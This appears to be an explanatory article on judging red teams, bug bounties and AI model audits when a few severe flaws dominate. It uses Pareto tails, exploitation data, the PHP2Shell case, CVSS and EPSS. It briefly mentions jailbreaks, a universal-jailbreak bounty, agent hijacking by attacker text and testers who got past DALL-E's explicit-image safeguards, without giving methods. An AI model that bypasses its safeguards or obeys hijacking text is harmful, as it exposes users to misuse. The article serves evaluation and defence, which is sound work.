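# How to judge red teams, bug bounties and model audits when a few severe flaws matter most

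## What is being judged, and why counting findings misleads

Organisations use red teams, bug bounties and model audits to look for flaws in their software or AI models before someone exploits them. Each produces a list of problems, and anyone who pays for the work or relies on it has to judge how good the list is. The length of the list is a poor measure, because most flaws are minor and a few can do nearly all the harm.

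Testers are the people or programs that look for flaws, whether red teams, bounty hunters or auditors. The target is the software, model or deployed AI system they examine. A finding is one distinct flaw that a tester reports, after someone has merged duplicates with the same cause. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a flaw in an AI system broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. They reserve "incident" for an event that has already done harm or broken a policy. Testers mostly report flaws rather than incidents, so someone has to estimate harm that has not yet happened.

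### Three kinds of effort

A red team plays the attacker. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to *Kriegsspiel*, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began to use red teams to assess classified computer systems. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology still defines a red team this way, as a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation.

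The term "red teaming" is used more loosely for AI models. Testers usually learn what the model must not do, then try one approach after another to make the model do it. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, participants acknowledged that no best practices existed for this work. Two efforts called red teaming may therefore have little in common.

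What a red team delivers is more settled, at least at one large developer. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual contents of a report: the prompt and the model's output, a category, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester chose that level. OpenAI's staff read the reports first. They compare the examples with company policy, turn some of them into automated tests, and describe the exercise in a system card, the public document on a model's properties and risks.

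A bug bounty pays for results. NIST's *bug bounty* entry describes it as a way of paying people who report software errors that might allow exploitation. Some bounties now cover AI behaviour too. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for misuse and safety problems that fall outside the usual definition of a security hole. OpenAI's in-house safety and security teams are the first to read and sort the reports, and can pass them between the company's two bounty programmes.

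*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditing of leading AI developers as rigorous outside verification of their safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep access to non-public information, which can include training records and board minutes as well as the model. A finding may therefore be a false company statement or a missing control rather than a flaw in a model's behavior. The audit report covers the scope, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, how much confidence they deserve, how long and under what conditions they hold, and what the company should fix. Directors, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full report, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

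Directors will soon have more of these reports to read. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that, under the accord, an independent external auditor assesses whether each company's internal controls work and a board committee evaluates the auditors' reports. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, though there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

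### Three questions that look alike

A director reading such a report may want to know how good the tester is, how much the effort reduced risk, or how much risk remains. These questions can have opposite answers, though people often treat them as one.

Suppose two invented systems, Alder and Birch, have severe flaws that would each do equal harm. Alder has ten. Its tester finds four and its owner repairs three. Birch has one, which its tester finds and its owner repairs. Birch's tester therefore found 100% of the severe flaws and Alder's found 40%, though one out of one is thin evidence of skill. The work on Alder still did more good, because it removed three severe flaws rather than one, but Alder has seven left and Birch has none. In practice, nobody knows how many severe flaws a system had at the start, so the tester's skill, the good the work did and the danger that remains each need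 separate evidence.

Definitions of red teaming seem to disagree because finding flaws is separate from repairing them. According to CSET, red teaming only attempts to measure security and does not improve it, while NIST says improvement is the red team's objective. Both positions are defensible, because any improvement comes from what the owner does with the report. Ahmad and colleagues describe how red teamers testing DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found a category of inputs that got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. If it had shelved the report, the testers would have been just as skilled, but the risk would have been no lower. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming without such follow-up "performative".

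Residual risk, the risk from flaws that remain after testing, is the hardest of the three to assess. Testing can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Yet CSET observes that people tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe. Auditors have faced the same problem for longer. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job that auditors do. AI developers also keep changing their systems, so an audit conclusion that was accurate when the auditors signed it can mislead within days or weeks.

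### Severity, triage and the heavy tail

Severity is how much harm a flaw could do if someone exploited it, as rated on a stated scale. Many scales have four levels: low, medium, high and critical. A severe finding is one at or above a threshold that the judge sets before testing, for example "high or worse".

Triage, the work of checking whether a report is real, new and correctly rated, is needed because time is limited. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notes in its guide that developers probably cannot deal with every valid report as it arrives. They need some measure of severity to separate a critical flaw that needs immediate action from a rare one that is hard to exploit.

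A true positive is a report that reviewers confirm as a real flaw. With ordinary software, they often confirm it by repeating the steps and watching the program fail. AI models may respond differently each time, so reviewers need a rule for how often a failure must recur. For cases in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's AI agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. A hijacking that works four times in ten does not qualify, although it can still harm users. Two programmes with different rules can therefore count different numbers of true positives from the same tester's reports.

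A real flaw can also easily fail triage because the reporting form asks for too little detail. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the user accessed it, but most of the systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

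Even with perfect triage, adding up findings can mislead if their severity has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large values make up much of the total. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if a billionaire joined a room of a hundred people, that one person would hold nearly all the wealth in the room. Height does not, and adding the tallest person in the country to the same room would barely change the average height.

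The standard mathematical form is the Pareto distribution. Let X be the size of an item picked at random, in units of the smallest size that counts. Then, for any x of 1 or more,

P(X > x) = x^(−a)

The chance that an item is larger than x equals x raised to the power minus a, where a is the tail index. If a is 1, one item in 10 is larger than 10 and one in 100 is larger than 100. If a is 2, one item in 100 is larger than 10 and only one in 10,000 is larger than 100. The smaller the index, the more the largest values dominate. When a is greater than 1, the largest fraction p of items holds a share p^(1 − 1/a) of the total. With an index of 1.16, the top fifth holds 80% of the total, which is the "80/20 rule". With an index of 3, it holds about 34%. When a is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of a sample never stabilizes because eventually a new item outweighs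 all the earlier ones.

Earthquakes show how counting events can mislead when a few are much larger than the rest. Each step of one magnitude makes an earthquake roughly ten times rarer but releases about 32 times as much energy, which gives the distribution of energy a tail index of about two-thirds. A region might have a hundred earthquakes of magnitude 5 for every one of magnitude 7, yet the magnitude 7 releases about ten times as much energy as all hundred together. Records of exploitation and bounty payments suggest that flaws in software and AI models are also very unequal, though whether they are as unequal as earthquakes is an empirical question.

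### North and South

Suppose a company hires two red teams, North and South, to test its AI systems. They report the following findings, with each team rating the severity of its own.

| Severity | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 5 |
| Medium | 9 | 2 |
| High | 1 | 0 |
| Critical | 0 | 1 |
| All findings | 60 | 8 |

North wins on count, 60 to 8, but South found the worst flaw, the only critical one. If the judge counts only findings at or above a chosen severity, the result depends on the threshold, so someone who set it after seeing the table could pick the winner. North leads 10 to 3 at "medium or worse", the teams tie at one each at "high or worse", and South leads 1 to 0 at "critical".

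Average severity is also an unreliable measure, because testers can raise it by withholding true but minor findings. If the four severity levels score 1, 2, 3 and 4, North has 71 points over 60 findings, an average of 1.18, and South has 13 points over 8, an average of 1.63. These scores are only placeholders, since how many low findings equal one critical finding needs a separate argument. South could have raised its average to 2.67 by not reporting its five low findings.

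The attack success rate, which many AI red-teaming reports feature, has a similar weakness. It is the share of attempted attacks judged to have worked. In a survey of 23 AI red-teaming tools, CSET points out that such summary figures compress the variation between individual prompts and responses. For each of two models, 20 of 1,000 attacks may succeed, a rate of 2%, even though one model gave twenty rude replies and the other gave twenty working answers to a dangerous request.

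Some bounties are already designed to avoid this problem. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes tricks that merely make a model use rude language or return information that any search engine would find. OpenAI goes further in its separate, private bounty for biological risk. It offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single reusable input or method that defeats a model's safeguards across a set of forbidden requests, and promises nothing definite for anything less. Under those terms, North's fifty low-severity findings would earn little or nothing.

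This doesn't make South the better team. Its advantage rests on one rating, and if a reviewer lowered that finding to medium, South would have nothing above medium. The critical finding may also have been luck. The table also doesn't show how long each team worked, what access it had or what it was looking for. CSET compares the choice to a bank that wants its vault tested. A bank worried about burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about con artists hands over personnel files. Neither team should be expected to find what the other was equipped to find. North's long list may also be valuable if the company fixes all sixty flaws and some would have been dangerous in combination.

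### The order of a sound judgment

Choosing between North and South, or judging either alone, takes seven steps. The order matters because a mistake in an early step spoils the later ones.

1. Fix the severity threshold and the severity weights before testing starts. A severity weight is the number of points or amount of money given to a finding of each level. All three questions depend on this step.
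2. Check the ratings and remove duplicates. With the weights, the corrected ratings and a record of what the owner has repaired, a judge can estimate how much the effort reduced risk.
3. Equalise conditions, so that both testers have the same target, access, effort and definition of success. Without this no one can say which tester is better.
4. Test the difference, by working out how often luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the results. This also bears on which tester is better, and when severe findings are few the answer may be that nobody can tell.
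5. Calibrate on known flaws. A planted flaw is one that the judge puts into a target, or leaves there, to see whether testers find it. The share they find is direct evidence of skill, and it is also the main link between what testers reported and how much risk remains.
6. Interpret silence. A report with no severe findings can mean a sound target or a weak search, and the find rate on planted flaws helps to tell them apart. This is where an estimate of residual risk comes from.
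7. Set the pay for the next round. Payment answers none of the three questions, but it changes what testers look for. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to optimise a metric once it becomes a target, at the expense of whatever the metric was meant to capture. A company that pays by the finding should expect more reports like North's.

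## How unequal flaws are: what exploitation and bounty data show

The best evidence on how unequal flaws are comes from records of attacks. Security products log attempts to exploit known flaws, so researchers can count the attacks on each one. In *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, Allodi used logs from the security company Symantec covering 75.7 million attacks on 374 flaws in four types of software between July 2009 and December 2012. The last three columns show the share of attacks that targeted the most-attacked flaws in each type of software.

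| Software | Flaws | Attacks (millions) | Top 20% of flaws | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 87 | 47.3 | 99.6% | 96.5% | 91.3% |
| Office and similar | 146 | 3.16 | 99.5% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| Browsers | 55 | 0.55 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 68.2% |
| Browser plugins | 86 | 24.75 | 46.9% | 31% | 24% |

About four of the 87 Windows flaws, or five per cent, drew about 43 million attacks. That was more than half the total for all 374 flaws.

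Plugins such as Flash Player and Java are the exception, but even there the top 5% of flaws drew nearly a quarter of the attacks. Allodi suggests that people seldom update plugins, so old flaws keep attracting attacks. Java flaws published from 2010 onwards followed the same pattern as the other software, but there were few of them.

Allodi's tentative explanation for why attackers concentrate so heavily is the "Law of the Work-Averse Attacker", which holds that someone who already has a reliable way into many machines gains little by building another. In the records for QuickTime and Internet Explorer, a new exploit tended to rise as an older one declined, and the leading exploit was ahead of the rest by a factor of at least ten. If this explanation is right, the number of attacks on a flaw depends partly on what other exploits attackers have. One of two equally dangerous flaws could draw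 nearly all the attacks, and fixing it would send attackers to the other.

### Power law or log-normal

Allodi also tested whether the attack counts follow a power law, the family that includes the Pareto distribution. The main alternative was the log-normal distribution, which arises when a quantity keeps growing by random percentages, so that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The two can look alike over most of their range but differ at the extreme. Under a power law with a tail index of 0.5, 32% of the flaws that draw more than some large number of attacks also draw more than ten times that number, and this percentage stays the same however large the number is. Under a log-normal distribution, the percentage shrinks as the number grows, and the theoretical average is always finite.

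Small counts are noisy, so for each type of software Allodi fitted a power law only to the flaws above a cutoff, choosing the cutoff that gave the closest fit. He then fitted 10,000 random resamples of the data in the same way and rejected the power law if fewer than a tenth of them fitted worse than the real data. Finally, he compared how probable the data were under each distribution.

The data were inconsistent with a power law for plugins but consistent with one for the other three types, although the browser result rests on only 19 flaws. A log-normal distribution fitted slightly better than the power law for all four types, but the difference was statistically significant only for plugins. An exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, fitted far worse in almost every case. Attack counts therefore clearly have a heavy tail, but its exact shape is unsettled. Allodi attributes this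 uncertainty to the small number of flaws, since a sound test needs roughly a hundred data points and none of the four fits had that many above its cutoff.

Anyone who borrows his exponents should convert them first. They describe the density, the relative frequency of flaws with exactly x attacks, while the tail index describes the chance of exceeding x. The density exponent is always larger by one:

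density ∝ x^(−α) means P(X > x) ∝ x^(−(α − 1)), so a = α − 1

Allodi's estimates of 1.31 for Windows, 1.50 for office software and 1.60 for browsers therefore correspond to tail indices of 0.31, 0.50 and 0.60. Mistaking 1.31 for the tail index would imply that the top fifth of Windows flaws drew 68% of attacks, when the real figure was 99.6%.

All three indices are below 1, which makes the theoretical average infinite, although the margin of error for browsers extends above 1 (0.20 to 1.27). They are also below the index for earthquake energy, which is two-thirds. If the power law holds, attacks are spread over flaws at least about as unequally as energy is over earthquakes.

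Suppose attacks on the sixty flaws in North's list were spread as unequally as attacks on flaws in office software, which had a tail index of one-half. For n flaws with that index, the attacks on all the others add up, on average, to (n − 1)/(n + 1) times the attacks on the most attacked one. For North that is 59/61, or 97%, so a single flaw would typically draw about as many attacks as the other 59 together. If attackers targeted all sixty equally, the other 59 together would draw 59 times as many attacks as any single flaw.

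### How many flaws attackers use at all

Allodi's figures cover only flaws that somebody attacked. Attackers ignore most published flaws, so the inequality across all of them is greater still.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). That equals 1.4% of the number of flaws added to CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, in the same six months. VulnCheck's count for all of 2025 was 884 (*State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026).

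That 1.4% divides newly exploited flaws of any age by newly published ones, so it isn't the chance that attackers will use a newly published flaw. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 exploited flaws had been public for more than a year before evidence of exploitation appeared, and 55 for more than four years. Tracking the flaws from a single year gives a better estimate. VulnCheck's *Exploit Intelligence Report 2026* (2026) finds that attackers have so far used about 1% of the flaws with 2025 catalogue numbers, a share that can still rise. More than a quarter of those flaws had public exploit code or details by the end of the year, so the existence of an exploit is a weak sign that anyone will use it.

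Multiplying this 1% by Allodi's top 5% suggests that about one published flaw in 2,000 might draw nine-tenths of the attacks. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two figures come from different decades and different kinds of records.

The ratio of newly exploited flaws to published flaws has fallen from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023, but attackers have not become less active. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% on the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Finding more flaws that nobody exploits lowers the ratio without changing anyone's safety.

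These counts also depend on what qualifies as exploitation. VulnCheck's *Coverage Criteria* include any flaw that has been publicly reported as exploited, or that attackers have used against the company's own decoy systems. A flaw used in one break-in therefore counts the same as one used in a million. The decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and only 12 of those 61 appear in the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. runZero's *KEVology* explains that CISA's catalogue is meant to tell federal agencies what to fix first, not to list every exploited flaw.

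VulnCheck has a commercial interest in these numbers. A long list of exploited flaws makes its data look valuable, and so does a low exploitation rate, because customers then need help finding the few flaws that matter. The finding that attackers use a small minority of flaws doesn't depend on the exact totals, but a comparison between two half-years might.

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws in the catalogue that were found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Because this is close to the 1.4% for all flaws, he concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others. He may be right, but the comparison is weak. The 1.3% is the exploited share of a fixed group of flaws, many of them published only months earlier, while the 1.4% is the mixed ratio described above. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could also plausibly be anywhere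 from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

### Two flaws in PHP

In October 2026, a pair of flaws known as PHP2Shell showed how a single finding can outweigh many others. The flaws were in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that they were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity because they could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

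Researchers at the security firm Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, on 11 August. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that they found them through a programme in which OpenAI gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. The foundation's security staff made fixing the flaws their top priority. When the fixes came out on 21 October, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. All this happened before anyone had confirmed a break-in. A tally of the year's findings would count these flaws as two entries, alongside tens of thousands of others that no attacker is known to have used.

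One of the flaws shows why it is hard to judge testers by severity. It was found in 2024, in PHP's first outside security audit in several years, when the developers knew of no way to run code with it. Every fix they considered risked breaking other software or slowing it down, and work stalled for months. Calif then built a working exploit, and the foundation saw the full impact. The flaw was just as dangerous in 2024, but a judge scoring the audit at the time would have given the finding modest credit because nobody had yet proved the danger.

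In November the PHP project patched seven more critical flaws that could let attackers run code (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). One of them had been only partly fixed in October.

### What attack records miss

PHP2Shell also shows why attack volume is a poor measure of harm. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. Yet *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed. According to experts in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), most of the available exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. If Symantec's sensors had logged those millions of failed attempts,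 the PHP flaws would have ranked near the top of a table like Allodi's.

Successful attacks were much harder to count. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each reported one and then withdrew the claim. By 26 October a researcher had watched attackers break into decoy servers, and CISA had confirmed exploitation. Two days later Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and breach a network linked to the US government. If that report is correct, a couple of dozen intrusions probably did more damage than all the failed attempts.

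Targeted attacks like these barely show up in volume data. Allodi's records come mostly from consumers' computers, which skilled attackers seldom single out, and he warns that his results apply only to untargeted attacks. A flaw that a spy agency uses once, against one ministry, would rank at the bottom of his distribution. His percentages measure how unequally attackers spread their effort across flaws, and the harm could be spread more or less unequally than that.

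Repaired flaws cause a different problem, because a successful repair leaves no trace in the attack record. At the end of October, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. That question cannot be answered from attack counts, since nobody can observe what attackers would have done to unpatched websites. For the same reason, judging testing by attack counts undervalues the best testing. If a tester finds a severe flaw and the owner repairs it everywhere before attackers learn of it, the flaw draws no attacks, exactly like a harmless one. Some of the 1,047 AI-found flaws with no known exploitation may be severe flaws that were repaired in time.

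### Who makes the severe findings

If few flaws matter, few testers will have found one, even if all testers are equally good. Suppose 106 testers report ten flaws each, and every flaw has the 1.3% chance of exploitation that Garrity found for AI-assisted discoveries. Attackers would exploit about 14 of the 1,060 flaws. On average, about 13 testers would have found at least one of these, and the other 93 would have found none. A league table would credit all the exploited flaws to 12% of the testers, even though they were no more skilled than the rest.

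Testers also differ in what they look at. VulnCheck's figures on who first reports that attackers are using a flaw are indirect evidence of how much this matters, because these organisations spot attacks rather than flaws. Seventy-nine organisations were first to report attacks on the 495 newly exploited flaws. Six of them were first for 267 flaws, or 54%, while the other 73 averaged about three each. Patchstack, which led with 70, specialises in WordPress, and website-management software, much of it WordPress plugins, accounted for a third of the 495. A high count can therefore come from watching a busy area. First reports are also much less concentrated than the attacks themselves, where the top tenth of Windows flaws drew 96.5%.

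The two PHP flaws can make severe findings look widely shared or concentrated in one team, depending on how credit is given. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws as Calif in their own audits. The four teams have eight critical findings in total if each team's findings count, but if only the first report counts, Calif has two and the others have none. Calif itself credits another researcher with the original discovery, and the 2024 audit could also be credited with one of the flaws.

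### Flaws in AI models

Nobody appears to have published records like Symantec's for flaws in how AI models behave. The nearest figures cover the software around the models. Garrity counts 28 flaws in AI products among the 495 exploited flaws, including in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows. Attackers who got in through Langflow stole passwords and keys and installed cryptocurrency miners. These are ordinary software flaws, so we can learn little from them about how harm is distributed across jailbreaks and other model failures.

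Such a distribution would be hard to measure. Most evidence of attempts to misuse a model is in the developer's private logs. Reports from different people are hard to match because most reporting forms collect little information about the model. Public records of AI incidents cover harm that became known, so they omit any flaw that a tester caught before it caused harm.

Even with full access to the logs, a reviewer would have to decide which prompts count as the same flaw, and that decision can create or hide a heavy tail. Suppose 1,000 prompts get past a model's safeguards and 900 of them rely on the same trick. If the reviewer counts each prompt as a separate flaw, none accounts for more than 0.1% of the total, but if the reviewer merges prompts with the same cause, one flaw accounts for 90%.

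There are still reasons to expect a heavy tail. Many products are built on a popular model, as they are on PHP, so one flaw can affect all of them. Like Allodi's work-averse attacker, someone who has a universal jailbreak also has little need for another. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every user at once, which limits the harm any one flaw can do. PHP can't be fixed centrally, and researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive the October fixes.

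Bounty terms are only indirect evidence of how unequal flaws are. OpenAI set the price of its biology bounty before seeing the findings, so the price shows what the company expected to matter. Allodi could not determine the shape of the tail with 374 flaws and 75.7 million attacks, so a red team with sixty findings cannot do so either. A judge should distrust any tail index for AI flaws unless it comes with the number of distinct flaws, the rule for merging them, and a statement of whether it measures attempts, successes or harm.

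## Deciding what a finding is worth

Judges usually have to estimate what a finding is worth before attack records can show whether attackers would use the flaw, so they have to rely on other evidence. For ordinary software, the usual starting point is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. It is owned by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams worldwide.

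### How CVSS arrives at a number

Scoring a flaw under CVSS 4.0 starts with eleven multiple-choice questions, called the Base metrics, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* puts in two groups. Five concern the attack: whether it works over a network or needs physical access, how complex it is, whether special conditions must hold, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something. The other six concern the damage. The scorer rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack reaches. The answers can combine in 104,976 ways, and optional questions about current threats and the user's own environment raise the number to about 15 million.

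According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), its scoring committee grouped the 15 million combinations, too many to rank by hand, into 270 sets and asked experts to compare the sets by severity. The Elo algorithm, which ranks chess players from the results of their games, turned these comparisons into a single order. Five committee members then marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the committee averaged their choices. Finally, it merged the sets with the most similar Elo results to fit the 101 available scores from 0.0 to 10.0, and added small adjustments so that any change in an answer would change the score.

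The bands are the same as in version 3. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists them as 0.1 to 3.9 for low, 4.0 to 6.9 for medium, 7.0 to 8.9 for high and 9.0 to 10.0 for critical.

A Base score describes a flaw apart from any particular system and assumes the worst about everything else. FIRST warns that the score measures severity, not risk, and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. Organisations can refine it with facts about their own systems and whether a working exploit exists. They have to do this themselves, because databases such as NVD typically publish only the Base score.

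### Why the scores rank flaws but do not add up

An Elo rating shows how reliably one player beats another. In chess, a 100-point lead means the stronger player should score about 64%. Applied to flaws, the same gap predicts how often an expert would call one worse than the other, not how much worse it is. If one flaw would cost its owner ten times as much as a minor bug and another a million times as much, experts would rate either as worse than the minor bug nearly every time, so those comparisons would give almost no information about the difference between ten and a million.

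Fitting the order into severity bands distorts the distances further. Critical flaws have 11 possible scores and low ones have 39 because the committee kept the old boundaries. So a flaw scored 8.0 is worse than one scored 4.0 but not twice as bad, and two flaws scored 5.0 do not equal one scored 10.0.

Averaging severity scores fails for the same reason. If one tester reports flaws scored 9.0 and 3.0, and another reports two scored 6.5, the second has the higher average, 6.5 to 6.0. But if the scores are replaced by levels, with low as 1, medium as 2, high as 3 and critical as 4, the first tester leads by 2.5 to 2. The result depends on the choice of numbers, even though neither set puts a less severe flaw above a more severe one.

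Small differences between scores also mean little. CVSS scores were meant to be accurate to within half a point. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* calculates that, with this margin, a flaw scored 8.9 is about 60% likely to be high and 40% likely to be critical. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a 2022 draft on the older version 3, found smaller discrepancies in the equation itself. Its scores were an average of 0.13 points, and at most 0.40, from the closest scores that fully match the experts' recorded opinions. This tests whether the formula reproduces expert opinion, though, and the experts could be wrong about harm. Raters also often disagree about how to answer the questions that determine a score.

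### What EPSS adds

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a flaw's score as the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. A statistical model trained on past attempts rescores every published flaw daily, using features such as public exploit code, online discussion and the type of weakness.

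Unlike severity scores, probabilities can be combined. If flaws are independent, the chance that attackers try at least one of them is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If ten flaws each have an independent 5% chance of being exploited, the chance that at least one is exploited is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If Allodi's work-averse attacker is typical, real flaws are not quite independent, and the chance may be lower.

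EPSS keeps improving by its makers' own measure. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 on this test, and perfect ranking would score 1.0. The company sells support for EPSS, so an outside comparison is more useful.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran one on version 4. They took 38,368 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025 and reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores each had 30 days after publication. They then listed the top 5% by each score, 1,919 flaws per list, and checked which flaws CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws over the following 180 days. CISA added 40 of the 38,368. The EPSS list contained 16 of those 40 and the CVSS list 5, while a random list of the same size would have contained about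 2.

CVSS did poorly partly because it gave so many of the worst flaws the same score. Of the 1,919 places on its list, 1,678 went to flaws tied at 9.8, and publication date decided which of the tied flaws made the list. Even the best possible choice among them would have raised the number of exploited flaws on the list only to 9. The result was closer for flaws published in the first quarter of 2026. Of the 11 that were exploited, 4 were on the CVSS list and 3 were on the EPSS list, but breaking ties differently could have given CVSS anything from 1 to 5. Eleven exploited flaws are too few to show which system is better.

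The ties matter when judging testers. In that one quarter, 1,603 flaws scored 9.8 or higher. PHP2Shell scored 9.2 despite the disruption it caused, though possibly on a different version of the scale. Flaws in the critical band evidently vary widely in importance, so even a count of critical findings can hide a heavy tail.

EPSS doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do or what defences the owner has. It predicts attempts, whether or not they succeed, and most of the early attempts on PHP2Shell appear to have failed. It also covers only flaws in the public CVE catalogue, so a new finding in a company's private system has no EPSS score, and the judge has to use the rate for similar published flaws.

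Scores can also change quickly. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw, CVE-2025-68613, whose EPSS score was 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% at 30 days. Its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 over the same period, because the researchers followed a rule of switching to NVD's assessment once one existed. CISA listed the flaw as exploited the following March. A judge should record the date of every score and compare testers' findings using scores taken the same length of time after publication.

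### The value of a report

CVSS covers part of the harm and EPSS part of the chance of use. The worth of a report also depends on what would have happened without it:

value = harm if used × chance of use × chance that nobody friendly would have found it in time

"Harm if used" is the expected loss from exploitation, in money or another unit that can be added. "Chance of use" is the probability that attackers would exploit the flaw if it stayed unrepaired. The last factor is the probability that, in cases where attackers would have exploited the flaw, no employee, researcher or other well-meaning tester would have reported it early enough for the owner to repair it. If exploitation would cost $10 million, the chance of use is 3%, and the chance that nobody else would have reported the flaw in time is 90%, then reporting it is worth $270,000, provided the owner fixes it.

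Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) argue for the last factor in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. They argue that a report is worth little if the company's own staff would have caught the flaw before any attacker did, or if no attacker would ever have found it. In the second case, repairing the flaw could even do harm, because a patch can reveal it to attackers.

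Once someone has reported a flaw, nobody can observe who else would have found it, but duplicate reports provide some evidence. Atefi and colleagues collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. They counted a report as a rediscovery if a different person had already reported the same flaw. They separated flaws in stable releases, which the public uses, from flaws that affected only development releases, which mostly testers use.

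| Browser and release | Flaws rediscovered | Average days to repair | Outside reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 8.63% | 81 | 1,297 |
| Chromium, development | 4.26% | 12 | 198 |
| Firefox, stable | 9.27% | 74 | 413 |
| Firefox, development | 12.37% | 103 | 285 |

About one flaw in ten had a second finder, but the last factor is probably lower than the roughly 0.9 this suggests. Repair ends the chance of rediscovery, so the low rediscovery rate for Chromium's development releases may reflect their 12-day repair time more than any difficulty in finding the flaws. Bounties also rarely pay for duplicates, so a second finder has little reason to report one.

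The study's curves for flaws that were still unrepaired partly correct for repair time. They put the chance of rediscovery on day t at roughly 0.01 × t^(−0.70) for Chromium and 0.01 × t^(−0.61) for Firefox. Over the first 100 days, these daily chances add up to about 10% for Chromium and 13% for Firefox. Because the study gives the 0.01 to only one significant figure, the true totals could be between half and one and a half times these figures.

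The average of one in ten also combines flaws with very different chances of being rediscovered. Most rediscoveries came in the first few days, and the rest tailed off slowly. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. A tester who reports a flaw from the easy pool has probably found it only a week before another tester would have. For a flaw that is hard to find, the last factor may be close to 1.

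Ease of discovery helps attackers too, so it would be a mistake to mark down every easy finding. Suppose attackers would find a flaw at a rate of a per year and friendly testers at a rate of f per year, and the software will be in use for T years. If both search steadily, the chance that attackers get there first is

a / (a + f) × (1 − e^(−(a + f)T))

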